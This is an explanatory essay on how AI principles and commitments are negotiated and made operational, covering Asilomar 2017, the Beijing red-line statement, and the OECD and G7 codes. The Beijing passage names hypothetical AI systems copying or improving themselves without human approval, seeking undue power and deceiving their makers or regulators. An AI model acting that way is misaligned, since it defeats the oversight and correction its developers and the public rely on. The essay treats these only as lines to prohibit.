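# How AI principles are negotiated and how broad commitments become procedures

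## What these documents are and how parties agree on a text

AI principles are published statements of the goals that people who build, sell or regulate artificial intelligence should pursue, such as safety, fairness or human control. Researchers, companies and governments began issuing them in large numbers after 2016. Many of the same groups have since tried to write commitments firm enough that others could see whether a company kept them. The documents run from the Asilomar AI Principles, which researchers endorsed in 2017, to the White House accord of 2026. Between them came intergovernmental standards, summit declarations, a treaty, a European code of practice and companies' own safety policies.

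Much of the disagreement about AI safety emerges only when parties draft a text. Few people dispute that someone other than the developer should test a dangerous model, but any draft that specifies who tests it, when, and what happens if it fails draws many objections.

### Kinds of document

A principle is a goal or value stated without specifying who must do what. A commitment is a named party's statement that it will follow a practice, whether or not the law requires it. An operational procedure is a commitment that also specifies who acts, what triggers the action, what method they use, what consequence follows, and who checks. One document can contain all three. The documents differ mainly in who adopts them and what happens to a party that breaks a commitment.

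| Document | Who adopts it | What follows from a breach | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of principles | Anyone: a conference, a company, an international body | Criticism, if anyone can show that a breach took place | Asilomar AI Principles (2017) |
| Declaration | Governments, usually at a summit | Diplomatic embarrassment | Bletchley Declaration (2023) |
| Voluntary commitments | Named companies, often at a government's invitation | Damage to reputation; in some countries perhaps a claim that the company misled the public | White House commitments (2023) |
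| Safety framework | One company, for severe risks from its most capable models | Whatever the company itself has provided for, plus outside criticism | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Code of practice | Companies that choose to sign | Loss of a convenient way to show compliance with a law; the legal duty remains | EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) |
| Treaty | States that ratify it | A breach of international law, and any compliance procedure in the treaty | Council of Europe convention on AI (2024) |

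A document's legal force doesn't determine how detailed it is. A treaty can consist almost entirely of principles, while a safety framework that only its author has signed can contain exact procedures. The bottom row of the table is the most binding, but a reader may learn more about what a company will do in the near term from the company's own policy.

The effect of a signature also depends on the type of document. A company's signature completes a voluntary commitment, but a state that signs a treaty usually has further steps to take before it is bound. *Guide for Negotiators of Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Mace, Mrema and colleagues, 2021), a handbook for delegates, describes the usual stages: governments adopt and sign the text, often "subject to ratification", then consider it at home, and a state accepts the treaty as binding only when it deposits a formal instrument of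 ratification. Even then, the treaty may have no legal effect until enough other states have done the same. To enter into force, the Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed ratification by 55 parties, and the developed countries among them had to account for at least 55 per cent of developed-country carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The second condition prevented small emitters from bringing the protocol into force without the large ones. Because a treaty binds states, it affects companies only through the laws and agencies that each state then sets up.

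A code of practice, by contrast, follows an existing law. A company that declines to sign is still bound by the law and must show in some other way that it complies, so companies sign partly for convenience. Signing a code is therefore weaker evidence of conviction than signing a free-standing pledge, though it probably constrains behaviour more.

### Ways of agreeing

People may mean quite different things when they say a group "agreed" on a text, and the difference matters most to the minority.

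The simplest method is a survey with a cut-off. Organisers circulate candidate statements and keep those that a set share of respondents support. At Asilomar the share was 90 per cent. A minority just large enough to push support below the cut-off can remove a statement without giving a reason or offering better wording, while a slightly smaller one has no effect on the final list. The method can also produce a list that nobody supports in full. Suppose 100 people judge five statements, the cut-off is 80 per cent, and a different group of 20 rejects each statement. All five statements pass, although every person has rejected one of them.

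Diplomats more often work by consensus, which means that they adopt a text without a vote because no party objects. The largest trial of the method was probably the Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea, which opened in 1973 and tried to settle the rules for the oceans in a single treaty. Buzan (1981), in *Negotiating by Consensus*, called it "a major international experiment in decision making by consensus". Consensus is attractive because a majority can outvote a state but cannot make it ratify. (Some American agencies have borrowed the idea for domestic regulation, where it is called negotiated rulemaking.) Consensus formally gives every objector a veto, but a government that blocks alone loses goodwill. A government whose participation the others badly need can bear that loss more easily than one they could do without. Mace and colleagues distinguished formal negotiation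 in plenary, with all parties present, from informal negotiation, which happens largely in private among smaller groups of key players. A delegation excluded from these groups may first see a compromise when it has become very awkward to reopen.

Diplomats put square brackets around words that they have not yet agreed on. A draft might read, "Developers [shall] [should] allow [independent] testing of [high-risk] [advanced] models." This could become eight different sentences, depending on which bracketed words survive. Of all these methods, bracketing best preserves an objection, because the objector's own words stay on the page for everyone to see. It is also slow, because each party has a reason to add brackets that it can bargain with later. Near the deadline, negotiators tend to trade brackets in batches or strike out whatever they still disagree on, so a word like "independent" can disappear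 even though no one argued against independent testing.

A single negotiating text removes the brackets. Roger Fisher devised the method, and President Jimmy Carter used it at Camp David in 1978 to mediate between Egypt and Israel. Fisher and William Ury made it famous in their book *Getting to Yes*. Simmons traces this history in *A History of Roger Fisher's Single Negotiating Text*. One drafter, ideally with no stake in the result, listens to the parties and writes a rough version. The drafter then asks each party what is wrong with it, without requiring anyone to accept anything or make a concession. The drafter keeps revising and asking until further changes would please one side only at another's expense. The drafter asks for a yes or a no only at that point, and on the whole text.

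The Law of the Sea conference worked from such texts from 1975, and a combined version issued in 1977 had been revised three times by the end of 1980. Buzan noted that a text of this kind has no status and commits nobody, yet draws states away from their scattered starting positions and is likely to have a substantial influence on the outcome. He added that it must reflect the main trends of opinion to be useful. That requirement should worry a minority, because the draft no longer records its objection, and the drafter may absorb the objection, soften it or decide that it lies outside the main trend. At the final decision, the objector has to weigh one bad article against an entire package. Delegates understood how much power this gives the drafter. In 1973, a fight over who would chair the conference's Drafting Committee left the committee politically crippled, and the work of finding compromise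 wording moved to the conference president, the committee chairs and informal groups.

### Vague words and unstated reasons

Whatever the method, negotiators who cannot settle a point can still agree on wording without fixing its meaning, or on an action without agreeing on the reasons for it.

Drafters sometimes leave wording vague on purpose so that parties who disagree can all accept it. This is usually called constructive ambiguity. Buzan gave two examples from the law of the sea. The 1958 convention on the continental shelf put the shelf's outer edge at a depth of 200 metres or at the limit of exploitation, so the edge could move outwards as drilling technology improved. A 1970 declaration used the phrase "peaceful purposes" without defining it, so a navy could read it as allowing anything short of aggression, while a state without a navy could read it as banning all military activity.

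There is a reasonable case for loose wording. It lets the parties agree on a text that each government can defend at home, and the text gives them a reason to meet again. The question may also become easier to settle with time. This matters in AI because drafters often do not know which tests will still be informative in two years, and a precise rule that turns out wrong can be harder to fix than a loose one.

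Critics reply that ambiguity only postpones the dispute. This is hard to deny, since in 1980, twenty-two years after the shelf convention, the new conference had an entire negotiating group working on continental shelf issues. The delay may not have done harm, because states had a convention in the meantime. A stronger objection is that someone, usually a company in the case of AI, has to apply the vague word before the parties meet again, and that party's reading becomes the practice.

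Here, "incompletely theorised agreement" means agreement on a rule or outcome among parties who disagree about the reasons for it. The term comes from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (Sunstein, 1995) describes how people in legal disputes agree on a result, and on fairly narrow reasons for it, without settling questions of fundamental principle. When they disagree on an abstraction, they move to something more particular. For example, two judges may both hold that a search was unlawful, one because she prizes privacy and the other because he distrusts the police. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) applies the term both to agreements on abstract formulas such as freedom of speech, which help people write a constitution, and to agreements on particular doctrines and practices, which help them live under one.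 Most AI principles resemble the abstract formulas.

Stix and Maas (2021) brought the idea to AI policy in *Bridging the Gap*. They were worried about a split between researchers who study present harms, such as biased algorithms, and researchers who study the long-term dangers of much more capable systems. They argued that the two groups could support the same measures for different reasons. Limits on publishing risky research, rules on military AI and policies against AI-made disinformation would each appeal both to people worried about fraud and to people worried about catastrophe. Stix and Maas thought the idea suited cases where the underlying disagreement looks intractable and the practical need is urgent. As a warning, they cited nanotechnology in the early 2000s, where a public quarrel between leading figures may have weakened the field's influence on policy. As an encouraging example,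 they cited a group of scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems, kept a high level of agreement on concrete goals, and helped prepare the 1972 treaty.

Such an agreement may also just postpone the dispute, and Stix and Maas conceded much of this charge. They called it a stopgap, and a brittle one, because parties who never compared their reasons cannot tell which future case will divide them. Acting early on one policy might also cut short a conversation that would have led both camps to a better one. They admitted that their proposal assumes an urgency that some people dispute. Still, if a company agrees to let outsiders test its models, the tests take place while people go on arguing about why they matter, whereas an agreement on the word "responsible" produces nothing comparable. Stix and Maas similarly contrasted a certification scheme that names its safety tests with the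 statement that developers should ensure responsible AI development. They called an agreement that reaches only the general statement a "worst-of-both-worlds scenario" because it discourages open argument about principle and does not deliver a policy either.

### From a principle to a procedure

The sentence "dangerous models should be tested by outsiders" makes no one responsible, because it leaves out who has to arrange the test. A drafter could repair it one detail at a time.

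The drafter first specifies who must act. The developer must arrange the test, and an external evaluator, meaning a person or body outside the company, must run it. The parties then disagree about which outsiders should qualify. A firm that the developer pays has a motive to win the next contract. A government institute lacks that motive, and its staff may hold clearances for work on weapons, but a company may not want to give an unreleased model to a state, especially a foreign one. University researchers are independent but often lack the computing power. The parties must also decide whether a small company that modifies someone else's model counts as a developer.

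The drafter must next decide what triggers the duty to test. The trigger can't be that a model is "dangerous", because the test exists to find that out. The drafter needs a threshold, a stated level of capability or risk at which the duty begins, or a substitute for one. The amount of computation used in training is easy to measure, but a cutoff based on it misses small models that turn out to be harmful and includes large ones that are harmless. A capability score is more relevant, but the developer usually measures it first and so decides whether its own duty has begun. The drafter could instead cover every frontier model, meaning every general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time, but would then have to say who keeps the list. Parties also disagree about timing. Some want the test before public release, while others want it before the company's own staff start to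 use the model, since a model can do damage inside the company too.

Parties who have agreed on everything so far disagree about how to test models. Evaluators will ask for weeks of access, a version of the model without its safeguards, and information about its training. The company will worry about theft, leaks and a competitor launching first. A fixed list of tests allows comparison between models, but companies can prepare for it and it goes out of date quickly. Letting evaluators choose the tests avoids both problems but makes results hard to compare.

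The drafter then has to say what happens when a model does badly on a test. The company might publish the result, repair the model and try again, or hold back the release until a regulator consents. A party that thought it was agreeing only to gather information may leave the negotiations when it realizes that it may be agreeing to let a test stop a release. Other parties will regard any test that cannot stop a release as being only for show. The underlying dispute is about error, because a false alarm delays the company by months, while a missed danger harms the public.

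The last step is to check the testing itself, because an evaluator might receive a weaker version of the model than customers will get, or might cut corners. Somebody needs the right to see both sides' records, and that takes money, expertise and usually a statute. Parties willing to accept testing as a custom often reject a check with legal powers because it amounts to regulation.

One possible result, with invented numbers, would read:

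> A company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations gives the national testing institute access to the model without its safeguards 30 days before release. The institute tests whether the model helps with biological or cyber attacks. If the model exceeds the institute's published danger level, the company holds it back until it tests below that level. The regulator may inspect the company's and the institute's records and may fine the company.

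Seven words have become four sentences, and each sentence has driven away some supporters, though it may also have attracted a few. A company that feared an open-ended duty to admit outsiders might prefer a fixed 30 days and a short list of tests, because a precise rule limits the company's duty. A precise rule can still be lenient, since a drafter could fill in all five details but set the threshold so high that no model ever reaches it.

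### The criticism of 2019

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 documents with ethical principles or guidelines for AI, including the Asilomar principles. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. The United States and the United Kingdom together accounted for 34, while no country in Africa or South America appeared except through international bodies. They sorted the contents under eleven headings, none of which appeared in every document. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, non-maleficence (avoiding harm, including safety and security) and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47.

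Jobin and colleagues reported the differences between documents as plainly as the convergence that many readers took away. Documents with the same heading differed over what the principle meant, why it mattered, whom it concerned and how to carry it out. On transparency, some asked for disclosure of source code, others for disclosure of how a system uses data or what its limits are. The remedies also varied with the issuer. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main proponents of audits, while technical solutions came mostly from the private sector. So even in 2019, some issuers meant outside inspection when they called for transparency, and others did not. A count of headings does not show these differences, so it is poor evidence of agreement on any procedure.

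In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) argues that AI development lacks the supports that medicine has for its ethical principles. He was responding to reviewers who had taken some comfort from the resemblance between AI principles and the four classic principles of medical ethics. Doctors share the aim of promoting the patient's health and owe the patient a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to put the patient's interests first, while developers in private companies owe theirs to shareholders. Medicine also has a long professional history, in which disasters such as the Nazi experiments and the Tuskegee syphilis study led to written research ethics. It has ethics committees, licensing boards and other tried ways of applying principles to individual cases. Doctors who break the rules can face a malpractice suit or lose their licence to practise.

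Without those supports, Mittelstadt argued, words like "fairness" hide political disagreement that comes out only when someone applies them, and the hard part of ethics is postponed. He added that wide agreement on a principle does not justify the particular rules people later derive from it, and that each rule needs its own justification. In the worked example, support for testing by outsiders does not justify the choice of 30 days. For evidence, he cited research on codes of ethics. One study found that the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, had little effect on the day-to-day decisions of software engineers and students. A meta-analysis found that the mere existence of a code had no discernible effect, and that codes had an effect only where organisations built them into their culture and enforced them. These studies concern the conduct of individuals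 at work, so applying them to a company's public pledges requires a further inference, though not an unreasonable one.

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) accepts most of this but draws a different lesson. It agrees, citing Mittelstadt, that the industry lacks proven methods for turning principles into practice, and proposes using the principles as the standard for an audit. Before a company deploys a system, its internal auditors would check how the system could violate the company's own declared principles. On this view, even a vague principle is useful because auditors can hold the company to it. *From What to How* (2019), a review of tools for applied AI ethics that appeared shortly before Mittelstadt's article, similarly describes the gap between principles and practice as large but holds that joint design work would be harder without a common framework.

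The reply answers the complaint that no method exists. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about accountability, since an internal auditor works for the company under audit, which also wrote the standard and may decide what its words mean. Mittelstadt's own evidence leaves room for a middle position. If codes change behaviour when organisations embed and enforce them, then it is useful to ask how a set of principles was put into practice and enforced after it was written. Some of what he found missing has since appeared, at least in Europe, where a law now backs the code of practice.

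Four questions help in understanding any of these texts. The first is who drafted it, because the drafter chose the starting point and, under a single negotiating text, also judged which objections counted. The second is what counted as agreement. Support from ninety per cent of survey respondents, silence from every delegation and signatures from a few chief executives are different kinds of agreement, even when the announcements sound alike. The third is what the drafters left open. The five details of a procedure serve as a checklist here, and the consequence and the check deserve the closest look because they are where a shared goal can start to require a signatory to spend money or give up freedom. The fourth is who filled the gap, which can be the hardest to find out because the answer may be in a reporting form, a technical annex or a company policy that comes out months after the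 signing.

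## How experts agreed on the Asilomar AI Principles by survey

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute hosted about 150 people at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, for two and a half days of talks on the future of AI. Entrepreneurs and researchers had founded the non-profit in 2014 to reduce extreme risks from powerful technologies. Its guests included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, leading figures from DeepMind and OpenAI, economists, philosophers, lawyers and a Hollywood actor. The institute chose the conference's 23 principles by a method closer to an opinion poll than to diplomats' bargaining over disputed wording.

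### From a long list to 23 principles

The Future of Life Institute wrote the first draft itself. According to its *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017), the organisers read existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI, compiled a long list of views on how to manage the technology, and condensed it by looking for overlap. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended, liked this approach. In *Patrick Lin Interview* (Conn, 2017), he compared the result to a meta-analysis of earlier proposals from Stanford, the engineering body IEEE and the White House. The comparison is a little generous, since a meta-analysis follows a stated rule for combining studies and the institute gave none. Looking for overlap could also have removed an idea found in only one report before any participant saw it.

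Before the meeting, the organisers surveyed the attendees, who suggested improvements and further principles. The organisers then revised the list heavily. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the new version. The schedule in *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) has two breakout sessions of two hours each, which allows about ten minutes for each of the final 23 principles if the groups spent all of that time on them. The groups added several principles, reworded others, and in several cases wrote competing versions of the same principle.

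Blogger and attendee Scott Alexander's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (Slate Star Codex, 2017) describes most of the candidate principles as "generic platitudes". The group at his table, moderated by a philosophy professor, reasoned its way to answers that seemed obviously right in hindsight. Friends at other tables told him that some people rolled their eyes at the project and others nearly came to blows over it.

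The institute then asked all the attendees whether they supported each version of each principle, and kept those that at least 90 per cent supported. Its account doesn't include the rejected principles, earlier wording or vote totals, so an outsider cannot tell what the objectors wanted. Some phrases in the final principles look like concessions to critics, though they could have been in the first draft. Under one principle, AI systems should be verifiably safe "where applicable and feasible", and another opens with "There being no consensus".

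Requiring a high level of support for each competing version probably favoured the milder ones. Suppose one version required outside tests before release and another required only that systems be safe. People who wanted the tests would usually accept the mild version as better than nothing, while opponents of the tests would vote against the strict one. The mild version would pass, and the strict one might well fail even if most voters preferred it.

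### What 90 per cent support establishes

The survey result is fairly strong evidence of agreement on any single principle. At most one participant in ten withheld support, and Slate Star Codex noted that the group included many researchers who were publicly sceptical about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people).

The result is much weaker evidence about the list as a whole, because every principle can pass the survey's cut-off even if nobody accepts all of them. If there were 100 participants and exactly 90 supported each principle, there would be 230 rejections, or 2.3 per person. If these were spread evenly, everyone would reject at least two principles. If the same ten people made all of them, the other 90 would accept the whole list. If each person's dissent on one principle were independent of their dissent on the others, about 9 per cent would accept all 23 (0.9 to the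 power 23).

Ninety per cent was the minimum, however, and some principles may have done better. The range narrows only when support is very high:

| Support for each principle | Average rejections per person | Lowest possible share accepting all 23 | Share if dissent is independent | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.3 | 0% | 9% | 90% |
| 95% | 1.15 | 0% | 31% | 95% |
| 97% | 0.69 | 31% | 50% | 97% |
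| 99% | 0.23 | 77% | 79% | 99% |

Each of the 23 principles needs more than about 95.7 per cent support (22 out of 23) to guarantee that at least one person accepts the whole list.

Real dissent was probably clustered, because someone who thought superintelligence a distraction had a reason to reject several of the five "longer-term" principles. Clustering leaves more people who accept everything, so 9 per cent is likely too low. It also means that a minority with a coherent objection could be outvoted on several principles without the result showing it. Conn lists 157 attendees, and if all of them answered, a principle would be kept with 15 objections and dropped with 16.

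After the conference, the institute put the list online for anyone to sign as a whole. CSER (2017), a Cambridge research centre whose staff took part, reported more than 1,500 signatures by the end of January, and the counter on the institute's page later reached 5,720. These signatures don't show that the signers agreed with every principle, because people sign lists that they partly dislike.

Signatories interpreted the Capability Caution principle, which warns against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, in different ways. The computer scientist Dan Weld told the Future of Life Institute that he agreed with it because scientists should avoid unjustified assumptions. But it bothered him that the principle seemed to imply superhuman AI was close, and he worried much more about job losses and terrorists. Roman Yampolskiy, who also signed, read it as saying that researchers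 should assume AI will become maximally capable and prepare for that. Lin supported the principles on beneficial research and shared benefit, but objected that they relied on consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter morally, without saying so. These are the kind of incompletely theorised agreements that worried Stix and Maas, because the signatories endorsed the same wording but would probably disagree about what to do next.

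### What the principles left open

Principle 22 of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) deals with recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself and then uses its new abilities to improve itself further. Under this principle, systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or number "must be subject to strict safety and control measures".

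The drafters used "must" in only three of the 23 principles, so it is a strong word here. But a procedure needs five details, and the sentence gives at most part of one, the trigger. Even the trigger depends on what the designers intended, so a company whose model wrote most of the code for its successor could reply that it had designed a coding assistant. The drafters did not specify who imposes the measures, what makes them strict, what happens if they fail, or who checks.

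The principles hardly mention outside testing. The general safety principle calls for verifiably safe systems but doesn't specify who should verify them. The nearest thing to an audit is principle 8, under which an autonomous system involved in a judicial decision should give an explanation that "a competent human authority" can audit. This specifies when an audit applies, what is inspected and roughly who inspects it, perhaps because courts already have judges who review other judges' reasons. Within weeks, Hibbard (2017) complained in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* that the two transparency principles, on judicial decisions and on the causes of harm, were much too narrow.

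The organisers regarded the looseness as useful. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, told Gizmodo that he hoped people would interpret "beneficial intelligence" in many ways, so long as developers were thinking about the consequences of their tools. The institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017) offered the principles as material for "vigorous discussion" and as "aspirational goals". This defence is reasonable for a discussion paper, but less convincing once somebody uses the text to demand particular conduct, as the institute did six years later.

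In March 2023 the institute published an open letter calling on all AI labs to pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) recounts that the letter cited the "widely-endorsed" Asilomar principles, particularly the one calling for advanced AI to be planned and managed with care to match its importance, and argued that this was not happening. The institute had now specified an actor, a trigger and a required action, none of which the participants in 2017 had voted on. As Mittelstadt's point implies, the pause needed its own justification, however many people had supported the principle. More than 30,000 people signed the letter. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind paused, although Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, who by then ran them, had both been at Asilomar.

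Politicians found the principles easier to endorse. California's legislature backed them in 2018. In June 2023 an Assembly member introduced another resolution, the California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), to support them as guiding values for AI development and public policy, without placing any obligations on companies. In August 2023 the resolution had passed one house and was in committee. AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists it as enacted.

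### The case against the Asilomar model

The institute chose Asilomar, where about 140 people, mostly molecular biologists, had met in February 1975 to decide how to resume experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Scientists had voluntarily halted some of this work the year before. Participants voted on a draft statement, which the organisers rewrote afterwards. Its main recommendation was that laboratories should contain new organisms with physical and biological barriers. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health turned the containment rules into guidelines for research it funded. The 1975 meeting therefore led to procedures backed by a funder, which the 2017 meeting did not.

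Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that the legacy of the 1975 Asilomar conference lies more in its approach to scientific self-regulation than in any specific rule. Critics consider this approach undemocratic because experts define the problem as one of safety, which they are qualified to solve, and leave out whether society wants the technology and who should profit from it. In the critics' view, the public hears about the question only after the experts have an answer, and regulators have to catch up.

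Blue and Hogan apply this criticism to the AI principles and add that industry's role makes the problem worse. Publicly funded scientists led the 1975 meeting. Paul Berg, its main organiser, warned in 2008 that its approach would come too late once corporate scientists dominated a field. A follow-up meeting in 2000, which many of the original organisers attended, had already concluded that commercial interests and polarised opinion made the 1975 model unsuitable.

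The conference records support much of this. Only invited people took part, and the institute opened its discussion pages to the public only when the text was finished. The seven-member scientific organising committee included Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Peter Norvig of Google and Francesca Rossi, who worked for IBM and the University of Padova. Elon Musk sponsored the conference and spoke at it.

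Blue and Hogan are less reliable on who attended. They put attendance at over 1,000 and say Meredith Whittaker, a prominent critic of the industry, was absent, but the caption to the group photograph names her. The human rights lawyer Anthony Romero and Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch spoke on a panel. Still, if it took 16 votes to block a principle, a handful of critics could not have done so. Blue and Hogan also claim that the list diverts attention to the distant future, which is only partly fair, since 13 of the 23 principles come under "ethics and values" and cover matters such as privacy and courts.

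Aguirre argued that the process should involve very diverse people but rest on the knowledge of developers, who understand what the systems can do and where they may be going. This is persuasive for a question like whether a safety test is feasible, but developers' knowledge gives them no special standing on how to share the wealth that AI creates, the subject of principle 15. Lin argued in Gizmodo that early norms were better than leaving research to the market, and that norms can work without law. His example was the United States, which had not joined the treaty against anti-personnel mines but followed it anyway. The US government departed from that norm when a war made the mines useful, approving their transfer to Ukraine in November 2024.

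It is harder to say whether the principles did the harm critics feared. They had no means of enforcement, so they were hardly a working system of self-regulation. They could still have made legislation seem less urgent, but Blue and Hogan give no example of a law the principles delayed.

### Expert texts from Beijing and a second Asilomar

Another gap, which Slate Star Codex noted in 2017, was that the attendees were mostly American and European and lacked similar contacts among Chinese and Russian researchers. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists that began in 2023, partly filled this gap. In March 2024 participants in Beijing issued a statement naming five red lines for AI systems: copying or improving themselves without human approval, seeking undue power, helping to build weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious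 cyberattacks on their own, and deceiving their makers or regulators about any of these. Bengio, Russell and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao signed it.

The line on self-improvement is clearer than Asilomar's principle 22 because it applies to what a system can do, whatever its designers intended, and makes explicit human approval the condition. It does not specify whose approval counts, so a company might argue that one engineer's consent was enough. The signatories also put the burden on developers to show that their systems would not cross the lines, and called for governments to register models above certain thresholds. They endorsed one text under their own names, so their agreement did not have to be calculated from survey responses, as it was at Asilomar, but the signatures do not show how many experts would have refused to sign. The statement bound no government or company.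 The dialogues continued in Venice in 2024 and Shanghai in 2025.

In April 2026 a different group of organisers held a conference at Asilomar on AI in the nuclear and biological fields. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) sets out the seven principles that resulted. The conference secretariat adopted them "on the basis of deliberations" among more than 100 experts. It does not claim that the experts agreed, and it gives no figure for their support. This method makes clear who is responsible for the text and lets the drafters keep a sentence that a tenth of the participants would have removed. One such sentence may be the demand that AI companies' legal and financial obligations reflect the "overriding priority" of preventing extinction, which industry participants might not have supported.

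Some of the nuclear provisions come close to procedures. AI systems must not start or authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and civilian and military authorities must be able to audit the data and logic of any system that supports such decisions. States should deploy new surveillance and command systems only if they are shown to lower the risk of nuclear use, although the principle does not specify who decides whether this has been shown.

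The text is less specific about companies. It calls on developers of frontier models to assess emerging capabilities before release and to support stronger oversight as risks grow, but it requires no external evaluator and sets no threshold. Berke and colleagues present the document as the first statement of an "ongoing Asilomar Process" that will need further research and implementation work. In the meantime, each developer must decide which capabilities to assess and how bad a result must be to delay a release.

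## How the OECD principles and the G7 code of conduct became a questionnaire

In May 2019, two years after Asilomar, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted its AI principles, the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The OECD is a forum where mostly wealthy democracies compare policies and write standards for one another. The G20 soon drew on the principles, and the G7 later wrote a more detailed code of conduct for AI developers. Since 2025 the OECD has published companies' answers to a questionnaire about how they follow that code.

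### How experts and governments wrote the OECD principles

In May 2018, the OECD's digital policy committee of government delegates decided to set up an expert group. According to the background notes to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the group had more than 50 members, from government, industry, civil society, trade unions, universities and the technical community. It met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee then drafted a text from the group's final paper, consulted other OECD bodies, and approved the draft at a special meeting on 14 and 15 March. Ministers on the OECD's Council adopted it on 22 May.

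The committee needed only a few weeks after the experts' last meeting, probably because governments had taken part from the start. The OECD's list of group members includes a representative of Poland's digital minister and officials from Russia's economy ministry and Singapore's media and technology authority. An official in an expert group can warn the others early that governments will not accept a sentence. This saves time, but it also lets a government block an idea before anyone drafts it. The OECD published a paper on the group's deliberations, so readers can compare the experts' ideas with the final text. However, the OECD's account of the process does not list what the delegates changed or who asked for each change.

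The 36 OECD member countries adopted the principles together with Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania, according to AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The OECD Council decides by consensus, and its Recommendations have no legal force.

The Recommendation contains five principles for everyone with a stake in AI and five recommendations to governments. The principles concern inclusive growth, human rights and democratic values, transparency, safety, and accountability. The recommendations include funding research and preparing workers for change. Testing appears only as one phase in the life of an AI system. The drafters did not specify who should do it, so a developer can follow the Recommendation either by testing its own product or by bringing in outsiders.

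### What the G20 adopted and what changed in 2024

In June 2019 the leaders of the G20 welcomed "G20 AI Principles" drawn from the OECD text. Six G20 countries had not joined the OECD's version: China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. The G20 supported the five principles but only took note of the recommendations to governments. The principles call for respect for human rights and democratic values. Chinese and American officials understand these terms very differently, and the loose wording probably made the principles easier for both governments to accept. China endorsed the goals without coming under the OECD committee's regular reviews of how countries carry them out.

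The first of these reviews, in 2024, concluded that the Recommendation was still a useful reference for national policy but that some provisions needed clarifying. Generative AI was one of the main reasons. The Council had already updated its definition of an AI system in November 2023, partly to make clear that it covers generative AI. In May 2024 ministers added passages on disinformation, misuse and environmental sustainability, and clarified what information developers should disclose.

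The most concrete addition on safety is that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. But the ministers wrote that "mechanisms should be in place, as appropriate", without specifying who is responsible for installing them, deciding whether to use them or checking that they work. After five years the Recommendation covered more subjects, but none of the additions set out an operational procedure.

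### How the G7 came to monitor its code

The G7 countries all belong to the OECD, so the G7's drafters had fewer governments to satisfy. The group started the Hiroshima AI Process at its summit in Japan in May 2023, in response to the spread of generative AI. In October its leaders issued guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations developing the most advanced systems. Earlier that month, the European Commission had consulted the public on the draft principles in a survey open for about a week. A company with policy staff could reply in that time, but a trade union or charity that had to consult its members probably could not.

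*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study of the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), describes the later steps. In December 2023 the G7's digital ministers adopted a wider package. Its guiding principles apply to everyone who designs, develops, deploys or uses advanced AI, and the code gives developers more detailed guidance through 11 voluntary actions.

In March 2024 the ministers committed to monitoring the code. *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024) records that they asked the OECD for ways to monitor how it was applied "by organisations choosing to implement it". The monitoring would therefore cover only volunteers. The G7 has no permanent staff and could hardly have inspected companies itself, so a questionnaire may have been the most that governments and companies would both accept.

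Twenty organisations in ten countries tried out a draft of the questionnaire between July and September 2024, according to a timeline in *Hiroshima AI Process*, by the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy. The OECD opened the final version on 7 February 2025. It had 39 questions in seven sections, and the OECD estimated that answering them would take three to four hours. Seventeen organisations had joined a task force that advised on the design, but Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of them submitted a report in the first round.

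### What happened to testing by outsiders

Under the first of the code's 11 actions, developers should identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life, partly through internal and independent external testing. One method is red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The G7 went further than the OECD principles by making developers responsible and calling for external as well as internal tests. It did not specify which systems need an external test, how independent the testers must be or what follows from a bad result.

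In the OECD's 2025 questionnaire, the *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, two questions cover this action most directly. Question 1c is about how an organisation tests whether a system is fit to move beyond development. Question 1f is about whether and how it uses "external independent expertise" to identify and assess risks. "Expertise" is much broader than "testing", so a company could truthfully answer yes to 1f because a professor had commented on its list of risks, even if no outsider had ever used its models. The broader word may have had a practical purpose, since some respondents were consultancies with no model of their own to test.

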